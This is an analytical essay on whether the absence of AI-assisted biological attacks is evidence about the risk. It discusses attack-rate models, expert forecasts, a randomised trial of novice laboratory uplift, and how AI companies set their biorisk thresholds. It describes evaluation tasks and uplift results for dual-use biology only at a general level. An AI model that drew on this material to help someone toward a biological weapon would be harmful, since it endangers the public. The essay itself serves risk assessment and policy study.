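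Righetti's model of lone attackers, which estimates attack rates, also implies that eighteen months without an attack is weak evidence. Such a period is only about 1.01 times as likely at his rate of 0.15% a year without a capable AI assistant as at his rate of about 1% a year with one. Even at the top of his range for the AI scenario, about 13% a year, there is an 83% chance of eighteen months without an attack. His central estimates translate into 2,000 expected deaths a year without the assistant and 14,000 with it. These are averages over many possible years, nearly all of which would have no deaths. The assistant could therefore add 12,000 expected deaths a year even if no attack occurred for decades.

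Smaller attacks should appear before larger ones, and counting them makes the absence of attacks slightly more informative. Righetti assumed that only one release in five would grow into an epidemic. Including the failed releases brings the rate in his AI scenario to about 5% a year. At that rate, the chance of eighteen months without a release is 92%. Some failed releases would also kill too few people to count as mass-casualty attacks, or would be mistaken for natural illness.

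*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports more alarming figures from a larger survey, in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 12% for AI's dangerous capabilities and also at 12% for AI-enabled weapons, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Assuming no efforts to reduce the risks, the figures were above 20%. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), so a huge cyberattack would count. Spread evenly over five years, a 12% risk is about 2.6% a year. Even if all of that risk were biological, eighteen months without a catastrophe would be 96% likely.

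Under all of these forecasts, including the alarming ones, eighteen months without an attack was the likely outcome, so it neither discredits nor confirms any of them.

### Preparation time and stronger models

The calculations so far count the whole window, as if an attacker could act on the day he got access to a model, but past attackers needed weeks or years. With a lag of twelve months, an attack that began with a model's help could occur only in the last six months of the window. A rate of one attack a year would then leave a 61% chance of no attacks, and the ceiling would rise from two attacks a year to six. With a three-month lag, the ceiling would rise only to about 2.4.

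The lag matters most for the strongest models. If preparation takes a year, the absence of attacks in late November 2026 can reflect only models released by late November 2025. Only four of the models whose developers declared a crossing or an alert had been released by then, all in 2025, and all four declarations were precautionary. On the same assumption, there has not yet been enough time to prepare an attack with Opus 4.6 or the Mythos models, so the absence of attacks is weakest as evidence about the models that Anthropic itself considers most dangerous.

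A quiet period is weaker evidence that the current rate of attacks is low if the rate has been rising. Suppose, using invented numbers, that models from the first six months of the window lead to attacks at a rate of one every four years, those from the next six months one every two years, and those from the latest six months one a year. If attackers needed no preparation, the chance of a quiet eighteen months would be 42%, compared with 22% if the rate had been one a year throughout.

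With a twelve-month lag between a model's release and any attack it enables, only the first and weakest models could have led to an attack so far, and the chance of seeing no attack in a year and a half rises to 88%. But expecting the next year to be similar would be a serious mistake, because the models already released would have a 53% chance of leading to at least one attack in that year, even if no company released anything stronger.

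Nobody knows whether real rates are rising like this. Better safeguards could hold them down, and the laboratory work may be so hard that stronger models barely affect the rates. The example shows only that a period without attacks is weak evidence about the future when the cause of the danger is growing and its effects are delayed.

### Predictions with dates

The best-known warning with a timeframe is *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), which Anthropic's chief executive gave to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July. He said that AI could already help with some steps of making a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. Fox News reported that, extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw a substantial risk that AI would "fill in all the missing pieces" and enable many more people to carry out large-scale attacks.

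Amodei was forecasting what people would be able to do by some time between July 2025 and July 2026, so the right test is what the models could do by then. Anthropic made its first precautionary declaration two months before that period began and first plainly judged that a model had crossed CB-1 about two months after it ended, so his timing was close. But he predicted more than the evidence shows, because a model can meaningfully help someone synthesise a known weapon without supplying every missing piece. He also hedged by speaking of a risk, and the later judgements come from his own company. He seems to have been roughly right about the direction and speed of progress, but the strong version of his claim remains unproven.

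At the same hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal summed up the witnesses' forecast as "two years before we see some of the biological most-severe dangers", as quoted in The Washington Times (2023). This was also about right if "dangers" means abilities, but wrong if it means attacks, because there had been none by the end of July 2025. Blumenthal may not have meant attacks, but his wording makes it easy to mistake a forecast of what AI could do for a forecast of what people would do with it.

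In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei said he would bet against biological attacks happening the instant they became widely possible. But he saw a serious risk of a major attack that might kill millions over "a few years of time", according to Axios' January 2026 *Behind the Curtain* column. After the release of Mythos Preview, he wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" those in cybersecurity, The Free Press Journal reported.

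The absence of attacks since January fits his bet but hardly tests his warning. If a serious risk means, for example, a 10% chance over three years, then three years without an attack would be the most likely result. The warning could still be correct and well worth acting on. But it is weak as a prediction, because we could learn much about its accuracy only from an attack, which it was meant to prevent.

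The clearest error among these forecasts was to underestimate AI capability. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey thought that no AI model would match a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. When the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio checked, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The participants' estimates of the risk are still untested.

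Forecasts of attacks can be hard to score even after the date has passed. In the American senator Richard Lugar's 2005 survey, which Righetti mentions, experts gave a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. The forecast came true if the Iraqi chlorine bombings of 2006 and 2007 count, but that is much less clear if the experts meant something more like the Tokyo subway attack. Even a complete absence of attacks would have been consistent with the forecast, since it gave that outcome a 50% chance too.

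The record is evidence against the prediction that AI-enabled mass-casualty attacks would become frequent within months of the first releases. None of the people discussed here made that prediction, and none of the surveys reported it.

### Would we be here to notice?

A clean record is especially unreliable evidence when the event is human extinction, because people can only look back on a history in which they survived. However high the risk was, everyone who checks will find that extinction has not happened, so the observation is equally certain under every hypothesis and its likelihood ratio is one. Philosophers call this an observer selection effect. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) points out a related problem, which is that humanity could not learn from an existential catastrophe and then build better safeguards.

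Survivorship hardly matters for the attacks considered here. After an attack like the one on the Tokyo subway, billions of people would still be alive to know about it. Even ten million deaths, the top of Righetti's range for a successful epidemic, would be about one person in 800. The record of such attacks is uninformative because they are rare.

### Estimates that no attack data can check

If the estimates of biological risk were badly wrong, the record of attacks would probably not reveal it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, argue that this is true of every part of such an estimate. They were trying to find common thresholds that all AI companies could use, and they measured risk as expected harm:

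Risk = N × P × H

N is the number of attacks people attempt in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the harm a successful attack does.

In cybercrime, data exist for all three. The FBI alone received 859,532 complaints in 2024, so an analyst who badly misjudged the rate of online fraud would soon find out. For sophisticated biological attacks, the paper puts N at effectively zero. Nobody has observed a full sequence from choosing an agent to releasing it successfully, so there are no data for P, and H is a hypothetical number of casualties. The resulting figures are "structured expert priors", meaning organised judgements that have never been corrected against a series of real events. Anterola and colleagues think that careful questioning can sharpen these judgements but cannot validate them. They proposed a numerical threshold for cyber risk and declined to propose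 one for biology.

The formula also shows why we cannot tell from the absence of attacks which explanation for it is correct. Their absence puts a limit on N × P, the rate of successful attacks, but not on either factor alone. A hundred attempts a year with a 1% chance of success produce one successful attack a year on average, and so do two attempts with a 50% chance. Both give a 22% chance of eighteen months without a successful attack. In the first case, attackers are common and incompetent, and a model that taught them the missing skills could be disastrous. In the second, attackers are already capable, and the main protection is that there are few of them.

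N and P can be partly measured, so the argument goes a little too far if it means that they can't be measured at all. Databases record some attempts that end in an arrest or an accident, which gives at least a minimum for N. P is itself the product of the chances of success at each stage, because an attacker has to get through every stage in turn. The paper lists six stages, from planning and obtaining materials to release and avoiding detection. If each had a 50% chance of success, the whole sequence would succeed about 1.6% of the time. Researchers can't stage attacks to measure P, but they can give untrained people a harmless version of the laboratory stages, with and without an AI model, and count how many finish.

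## Does access to a model get anyone through the laboratory work?

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them could use the best AI models of the time, with the safety filters switched off. About one person in seventeen completed the core tasks, and those with AI did no better than those without it. This is the best evidence so far that laboratory work stops most untrained people even when they have a model's help. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of trained scientists, or of the stronger models released in 2026.

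### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, so the participants were beginners at laboratory work. About four-fifths were undergraduates and half came from the biological sciences, so many knew some biology.

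The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models included Claude Opus 4 from the start and GPT-5 once OpenAI released it in August. None of the models ran with safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much they could help beginners without that protection.

Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Staff taught them safety rules and trained them for four hours in using language models, but did not teach them laboratory technique. Participants received goals without instructions and had to pick their materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive and growing, to assemble pieces of DNA, and to produce a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The other two tasks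 were measuring tiny volumes of liquid, before the core work, and measuring RNA, after it. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

In a trial run by the research nonprofit Active Site, four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Active Site's summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives the success rates for each task.

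| Task | Internet and AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where the AI group did better. If the models had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap at least this large in their favour about 6% of the time, just missing the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was slightly wider and met the threshold. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Because there were several tasks, one such result is only suggestive.

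People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed the step. This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the four before it, so a few persistent people can raise their group's completion rate at every step of a task.

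Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They chose this analysis after the fact, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance. The estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with AI as with the internet alone (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 85% chance that AI helped at all. For the whole sequence of three core tasks, the estimated ratio was only 1.32, well below the almost threefold gain that would come from multiplying 1.42 across the three tasks.

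A smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory supports the same conclusion. Ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, some with an AI reasoning model and some with only the internet. Those with the model did somewhat better, but with ten people the difference could easily be luck.

### How much help could the trial have missed?

Nine people completed the core tasks, and two or three more successes in either group would have changed the main result. Hong and colleagues had planned for many more completions, assuming rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The superforecasters and experts surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected fewer, but still predicted 12% and 27%.

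With so few successes, the trial had low statistical power. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the completion rate from roughly 7% to 12%, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. For a tripling of the odds, the chance was 73%. The 95% interval for the comparison on the core tasks is also wide enough to include an increase in completion from 6.6% to about 17% with AI.

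The trial makes it unlikely that the models turned most beginners into competent laboratory workers, which is roughly what the more alarming forecasts required, but it gives no reason to think the models were useless. People without AI finished about half as often as the forecasters had predicted, so the forecasters had underestimated the difficulty of the work as well as overestimated the models.

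The successes also seem to have clustered in a few people. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing a virus, only about 2% of the internet group and 3% of the AI group would have managed both, but the actual figures were two to three times higher. In the internet group, people who scored well on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells. This clustering matters more for security than the average result does, because an attack needs only one capable person. Five people did the core tasks in eight weeks with only a search engine and some videos, so even before AI the laboratory work stopped some beginners but not all.

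However, the participants had help that no attacker would have. They worked in a laboratory that someone else had built and stocked. The tasks were separate exercises that nobody had to combine into one project, and the DNA assembly was simpler than real work of that kind. Participants also did not have to obtain dangerous materials or hide their work. Hong and colleagues warn that their results do not show that participants could set up a laboratory or carry out a complete project by themselves.

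In other ways the participants were worse off than a determined attacker. They had 156 hours, spread over two months, and could not study at home, post questions on forums or write to anyone for advice. They were paid volunteers, whereas Aum Shinrikyo's members persisted for years. The participants also had little time to learn what the models were good for. In a post for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, one of the trial's researchers writes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the effect of AI in the real world. That seems right, because some of the trial's conditions made the work easier than it would be for an attacker, others made it harder, and we have no way to work out the net effect.

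### Why were the gains on a computer so much larger?

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much bigger effect among beginners given models of the same generation. The study, by the company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, took place entirely on computers. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between having AI models and having only the internet. Another 47, with scientific training and some programming experience, typically did one long problem each, either with AI models or with only the internet. They had up to 13 hours for the longest problems.

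Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to just over 17% with AI. Zhang and colleagues call this 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but those figures are odds ratios. The ratio of the two percentages is about 3.5. That is still a large gain, and the trial in Cambridge found no comparable one.

One of the tests was the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. It has become a standard way to compare a model's knowledge with a working virologist's. In the version Zhang and colleagues used, each question has four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if the person marks every statement correctly. Random guessing would succeed about 6% of the time on questions with four statements. Beginners with only the internet scored 5%, beginners with AI scored 28%, and experts without AI scored 22%.

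A model can do even better by itself. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) gives the leading model's original score as 43.8%, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering questions in their own areas. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of the virologists. The comparison may be a little unfair to the virologists, who had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Even so, the scores show that the models had the knowledge.

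In a benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions, someone who understands the experiment has already noticed that something went wrong, described it in the right terms and decided which details matter. A beginner at the bench may not know that his cells are dying. He has to notice the problem himself, describe it well enough for the model to identify it, and then judge whether the answer makes sense. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can do all this and so get much more out of the same model.

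The models also made mistakes that were hard for beginners to catch. When participants in the Cambridge trial asked for help with assembling DNA, the models frequently gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than those without it, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. Such errors matter more in the laboratory than on a benchmark, because a single one can waste a week and every later step depends on the earlier ones being right.

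Some laboratory techniques are also easier to demonstrate than to describe in writing. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI group rated it above any single model. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Those without it may have expected AI to be as helpful as its benchmark results suggest.

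Part of the shortfall came from how people used the models. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of a failing experiment is an obvious thing to ask about. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar problem on the computer tests, where models working alone often beat beginners using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49% by itself, while beginners with AI scored 25%. Uplift could therefore rise without any new model if people learned to use current ones better.

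Hong and colleagues found no sign that people who used the models more were more successful. That doesn't rule out a benefit from using the models well, because people who are stuck tend to ask more questions, which could hide it.

One of the computer tests, a long virology design problem, was an exception: beginners scored 58% with the internet alone and 53% with AI. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the paper the problem was based on, and they think this removed AI's advantage, because much of the models' help was in finding the right paper. An error in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected this test, so that explanation is only plausible. If it is correct, some of the uplift measured on computers comes from help with finding information, which matters less to anyone who already knows the literature.

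### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, such as telling by eye whether cells are healthy. People have long argued about whether it protects us from biological weapons, and how much the laboratory trials should reassure us now depends on the answer.

Sceptics of AI risk regard laboratory skill as the main barrier. If they are right, a beginner using a model trained on everything ever written about virology would still lack the skill he needs, and could gain it only through months or years at the bench, usually next to somebody who already has it. Their best historical case is Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme, which failed despite the cult's money and trained scientists. Their best experimental evidence is the Cambridge trial, in which nineteen out of twenty people with excellent models and a fully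 stocked laboratory failed to complete the core tasks. Chan and colleagues broadly agree, and conclude that AI mainly helps with digital tasks while tacit knowledge and physical work remain substantial barriers.

Brent and McKelvey of RAND, an American policy research organisation, hold that the barrier posed by tacit knowledge is overstated. Chan and colleagues describe the case for this view, that assessments relying on that barrier understate the risk. The most direct evidence for it is a demonstration that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from DNA that anyone can buy. If a model can correctly put the steps into words, they depend less on tacit knowledge than people supposed.

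The demonstration is good evidence against the claim that the instructions cannot be written down. It is weaker evidence about what a beginner would achieve, because it tested only the instructions, and a person can have accurate instructions and still fail at the laboratory work. The Cambridge trial tested how well people carried out the work.

The trial's results by task support Brent and McKelvey more than its headline result does. Hong and colleagues had expected beginners to find growing cells hard because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye, which people traditionally learn from a mentor, but 55% of the participants with only the internet managed it in eight weeks. Far more of them failed to assemble DNA, and much of the difficulty was in choosing the right fragments and materials from a list. That choice requires reasoning about sequences, which can be written down and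 which software can in principle do very well. Producing the virus was also hard, but participants could attempt it only after they had grown cells successfully, so its low success rate partly reflects people who never got that far.

My reading would be different if the beginners had breezed through the design work and then fumbled every step that needed steady hands.

Many of them managed the delicate work but failed at the design. The physical work is clearly hard, but tacit skill may account for less of the difficulty than the sceptics think, and better models could remove some of the difficulty that has other causes.

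Machines may take over part of the manual skill as well. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which an OpenAI model wrote the instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA correctly. Another system, BioMARS, combines AI models with a two-armed robot and grows cells about as well as people do by hand. Both show that equipment can do some tasks that once depended on people's manual skill. But someone still has to own the robot, load it and notice when it breaks, so these systems do not yet let a person working in a garage do without a laboratory.

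### What about people with training?

Aum's scientists and the FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters already had technical training. Beginners vastly outnumber such people, so even a tiny chance of success for each beginner could matter. But a model will probably help a half-trained person past the one obstacle holding them up long before it can help a beginner past all of them. A trial with beginners would therefore detect the danger only after models could already help people with some training.

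So far, researchers have tested experts mainly on planning. In OpenAI's 2024 evaluation of GPT-4, 50 experts with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about creating a biological threat. Those with access to the model were at most slightly more accurate, and the difference could have been due to chance. Accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the experts and by 0.25 for the students. In a RAND exercise from the same period, attack plans written with and without a language model did not differ significantly.

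Anthropic reported a larger effect in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In a trial, 33 biologists with doctoral-level training wrote protocols for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with a model scored 0.64 on average, where 1 is a perfect score, and those with only the internet scored 0.37. The difference was statistically significant, but the graders considered none of the protocols fully viable.

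The tests differ too much to establish a trend from 2024 to 2026. Still, a clear benefit to experts is what one would expect if models had improved and experts were good at using them. The result does not show whether a better plan leads to a better outcome in the laboratory. Beginners also made large gains on written tasks, but most of those gains disappeared when they did the physical work. Experts might keep more of their gains, because they can spot bad advice and already have the manual skills. An expert in a neighbouring field, who knows how to run a laboratory but has never worked with the organism, might gain the most.

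### The trials nobody has run

No controlled trial seems to have measured how much AI helps trained people with laboratory work, or to have repeated the Cambridge trial with models from 2026. When Chan and colleagues reviewed the field in September 2026, they still relied on the randomised laboratory trial from the summer of 2025.

This is partly because such trials are slow. The Cambridge trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to METR. Companies released four new frontier models while the participants were still working in the lab. The METR post proposes running a trial like this about twice a year to check whether the quicker benchmark tests can be trusted.

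Trials with experts would be harder. Experts are difficult to recruit, and they differ so much that two small groups might not be comparable. Researchers could account for these differences by having each expert do two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, and comparing the results. Deciding what counts as success in designing something new is harder. Such research would also need close supervision, because a successful participant could produce something dangerous.

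The gap in the evidence is even bigger for chemistry. All the laboratory trials described above concern biology, although chemical attacks have been far more common. Active Site says its method could extend to other skills, including chemical synthesis. Until someone runs those trials, the claim that the difficulty of laboratory work protects us from AI-assisted chemical weapons rests mostly on history.

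### What follows for the absence of attacks

Suppose that AI gave every would-be lone attacker the gain that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task. Righetti, also a senior author of the trial, put the chance of an epidemic caused by such a person at 0.15% a year without a capable AI assistant. Multiplying that by the central estimate of the gain, 1.42, raises it to about 0.21%, and multiplying it by the top of the interval, 2.62, raises it to about 0.39%. The chance of eighteen months without such an epidemic would be 99.8% without AI, 99.7% with the central estimate and 99.4% with the highest.

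These figures are rough, since they are based on a laboratory exercise rather than a whole attack, and they leave out any increase in the number of people who try. But they show why the absence of attacks is weak evidence that the companies' release decisions were sound. If the laboratory work stopped beginners, a company that released its models with no filters would most likely have gone the same eighteen months without an attack as one that took every precaution.

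The protection would also last only as long as the laboratory work stayed hard. The models' errors with DNA sequences were a large part of what went wrong in 2025, and Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology already make fewer of them. People are getting more practice with the models, and robots are taking on more of the manual work. These changes would not show up in the record of attacks until somebody had used them to prepare one. A repeat of the Cambridge trial could reveal them much sooner. If 20% of beginners with a 2026 model completed the core tasks, compared with 6% of those without one, the absence of attacks in the eighteen months since Opus 4 would be a poor guide to the following eighteen months.

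## Were the thresholds set below the point of real danger?

Developers had already given Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 the protections they keep for dangerous models by the time of the Cambridge trial. Beginners in the trial used the models without filters, and they finished the core tasks no more often than beginners who had only the internet. So the first thresholds were probably below the point where a model makes an attack likely. Part of that gap was intended, because the companies had chosen to act once they could no longer show that a model was safe. But part of it may come from a mistaken idea of what stops attackers, and nobody can count on that kind of gap at the next threshold.

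### Acting on doubt

In its system card for Opus 4, Anthropic divides its tests into two types. Rule-out tests can show that a model is below a threshold, because a model that does badly on them almost certainly lacks the ability. Rule-in tests, which can show that a model has crossed the threshold, are much harder to run, since the model has to succeed reliably at realistic tasks, and they usually involve a trial with human volunteers. Most of the company's tests were rule-out tests.

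When a model does well on a rule-out test, the company loses its evidence that the model is safe, but the result doesn't show that the model is dangerous. Anthropic's policy requires the stronger protections in that situation, so some of its threshold crossings will be false alarms by design.

A simple calculation shows why a company might accept this. Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous, H the harm it would do if released without safeguards, and C the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards work, they are worth having whenever p × H is greater than C. Suppose, with invented numbers, that H is a hundred times C. The company should then use safeguards whenever p is above 1%. If it had ten models that each had a 10% chance of being dangerous, it would be right to put safeguards on all ten, even though it would expect nine of them to turn out not to need them.

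Anthropic judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model before Opus 4, was far enough below the threshold, but it saw some improvement on tests related to biological weapons and expected a later model to come close. It then decided to put the stronger protections on its next top model even if it had not established a need for them. Anthropic said it wanted the protections ready before they were required and expected to improve them through use. The date of the first crossing therefore depended partly on the company's plans and doesn't mark the day a model became dangerous.

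In the main trial of Opus 4, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had estimated that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk.

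| Test | Anthropic's line | Result for Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| People writing a plan, with or without the model | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the internet score, significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 times |
| The model working alone on two long virology tasks | Ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | 83% and 72%, given five attempts |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | Concern at the experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, as 3.7 Sonnet already was |
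| Questions about biological weapons | Concern if it matched or beat experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | Beat them on 17 |
| Four sets of questions on laboratory research | Concern at human level on all four | Human level on three |

Opus 4's result on the planning trial was on the acceptable side of Anthropic's limit, but the company decided it was too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. That was sensible because the groups were so small. The ratio would have reached the limit of 2.8 if the internet group had averaged 22.5%, and Anthropic gives a range of 13 points either side of its averages.

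The other results were mixed. Only one, on a virology task, exceeded a threshold for ruling the model in. On the weapons questions, Opus 4 did slightly worse than its predecessor, though Anthropic thinks the human grading made that test unreliable. Biosecurity specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte questioned the model for three days and found substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but also mistakes that would have stopped many attackers in practice. In the planning trial, every participant had at least one critical failure.

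Anthropic had noticed that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. So it released Opus 4 with the protections on and continued its evaluation, rather than first testing until it knew the model's status. In the announcement, Anthropic explained that its policy allowed it to "err on the side of caution".

### Firmer words

A year later the companies wrote with more confidence. Stronger models explain some of that change, but the published evidence had not strengthened as much as the wording.

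Transformer's report on Claude Opus 4.6 quoted Anthropic as applying ASL-3 protections because of the model's "demonstrated capabilities". Anthropic had already used the phrase in November 2025, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5. In both models' system cards, Anthropic explains the phrase by pointing to strong performance across many evaluations, including coding, finance and office work, and adds that such a model warranted a full assessment. Its conclusions about weapons concern only CBRN-4, the level above, which it judged neither model had reached.

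In context, the phrase is weak evidence that Anthropic had confirmed Opus 4.6 crossed the lower threshold. The company may have confirmed it, or it may have stopped trying to find out because the protections were already in place and a firm answer would have changed nothing. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 on a set of biology tasks but was slightly less helpful in a trial with experts, whose protocols still contained errors that made them unworkable. Opus 4.6 probably belongs with the precautionary crossings.

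OpenAI continued to express doubts publicly for longer. In the GPT-5.2 system card, it repeated that it had no definitive evidence of the High capability and wrote that its models "remain on the cusp" of it. The test results fit that description. The models beat virologists at troubleshooting experiments, but scored below the median of 19 PhD scientists on open-ended questions about laboratory protocols.

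By April 2026 both phrases were gone from the biology section of the GPT-5.5 card, although OpenAI was still only "treating" that model as High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, uses the same verb. OpenAI was plainest about GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 with further training for the life sciences, writing that the results of its own evaluations "met our threshold for High capability".

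Outside testers disagreed about how much had changed by the time of GPT-5.5. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 exceeded every expert score on tests of biological knowledge. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a version with fewer refusals on scenarios involving biology experts, and found no broad increase in relevant ability over a version of GPT-5 without refusals. OpenAI may have dropped its caveats because it had changed its mind, or someone may just have removed them because they had been there for several releases.

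Anthropic's statements about CB-1 are harder to explain as editing, because the company had added its own judgement by the time of Mythos 5.1.

### Were the early models below the line?

Opus 4 and GPT-5 were probably below the point of real danger when used by beginners attempting biology. Opus 4 gave less help with planning than Anthropic's own acceptable limit, and the Cambridge trial also supports this conclusion, though it could have missed a moderate effect. This is still uncertain because significant help with obtaining a weapon would also have met Anthropic's definition.

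The published tests provide little evidence about whether the thresholds for chemical weapons were set below the point of real danger. Anthropic ran no chemical evaluations of its own on Opus 4 and relied on analysis by government institutes in Britain and the United States. OpenAI uses its biological tests as the indicator for both biological and chemical risk, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. That priority is defensible, but chemical attacks have been far more common, and a company using these tests could declare that a model had crossed a "biological and chemical" threshold without having tested its chemical capabilities.

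If the early models were below the point of real danger, the months when they were the strongest available are not evidence of what happens after companies release dangerous ones. Suppose Mythos Preview was the first dangerous model. The relevant period then shrinks from eighteen months to less than eight, and the highest attack rate that the record cannot rule out rises from about two a year to nearly five. If an attacker needed six months to prepare, only about seven weeks of the record would be relevant.

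In May 2025 Anthropic warned only that it could not rule out the danger, and a year and a half without an attack doesn't contradict that. This weakens the argument that the danger was imaginary because companies warned of it and no attack followed.

### What the tests leave out

Critics have long complained that these evaluations measure what a model knows, while an attacker also needs materials, equipment, manual skill and a way to release the agent. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) made this criticism when the strongest evidence concerned GPT-4 and Claude 3. It described an attack as a series of steps from a malicious intention through an idea, genetic data and a living agent to testing and release. The studies it reviewed covered only the early steps, where a user gathers information and plans.

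Those studies provided little evidence even on that part. In one, students with no scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack, and the researchers concluded that the models would make pandemic agents widely accessible. But no comparison group used only the internet, so the researchers could not tell what the chatbots had added. The studies that did include such a group found no statistically significant gain from chatbots, apart from a "minor uplift" that Anthropic reported for Claude 3 without full details. Peppin and colleagues' advice to study the whole chain still applies, although their conclusion that the models of the time posed no immediate risk is long out of date.

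*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) looked at eight companies for the research group Epoch AI, three weeks after the release of Opus 4. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had reached the top of most of the public sets within about two years. Ho and Berg argued that a poor score on such a test is good evidence of safety, but a high score is ambiguous because the questions leave out so much of the real work. A rule-out test is therefore less informative once models start passing it.

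They also found that outsiders could not check most of the other tests. Anthropic didn't publish the scoring guide for its planning trial or explain why it set the lines at 2.8 and 5. They pointed out that five times an internet score of 25% would be 125%. If the scale stops at 100%, no model could have reached that line. Anthropic's alternative was a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but if that means a gain of 80 percentage points, a model would have needed 105%, which was also impossible. On that reading, the trial could rule out the danger or leave it uncertain, but could not confirm it.

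Ho and Berg think sceptics may overstate the importance of manual skill, and they note that plenty of people already have access to a laboratory. They also warn that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, because a worrying result brings extra work and delay. So flawed tests could understate the danger as easily as overstate it.

The developers answer that if they wait for proof of danger, the harm may come first. Short of an attack, the most convincing proof is a rule-in result, which usually requires a trial with human volunteers. Companies may release newer models before such a trial ends, as they did during the one in Cambridge. Anthropic concedes much of the critics' case, writing in the Opus 4 card that it is unsure how uplift in a test translates into the real world and that experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge. It treats that uncertainty as a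 reason to add protections.

The developers have the better argument about the decision itself, and Ho and Berg agree that Anthropic was "largely justified". But the critics are right that crossing a threshold proves little more than that some tests were no longer reassuring.

### Two meanings of "conservative"

People who call the thresholds conservative may mean that they were deliberately set below the estimated point of danger, or that they measured the wrong thing. Twelve-tonne lorries might safely cross a bridge with a ten-tonne limit because the engineer calculated that it could hold thirty tonnes and left a safety margin. We would then know roughly how much more the bridge could bear. But the lorries might also cross safely if the engineer had thought weight was the danger, when the bridge will really fail because the river is wearing away its foundations. In that case, we can't infer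 from the safe crossings when it will fall.

The AI companies' thresholds show signs of a planned safety margin. Anthropic declined to clear Opus 4 despite a result within the company's acceptable range. It kept a similar limit for the planning trial even though it considers written plans a much weaker stand-in for an attack, and it says it did so to be conservative. For Opus 4.5 and 4.6, it also counted the best score from any version of the model saved during training.

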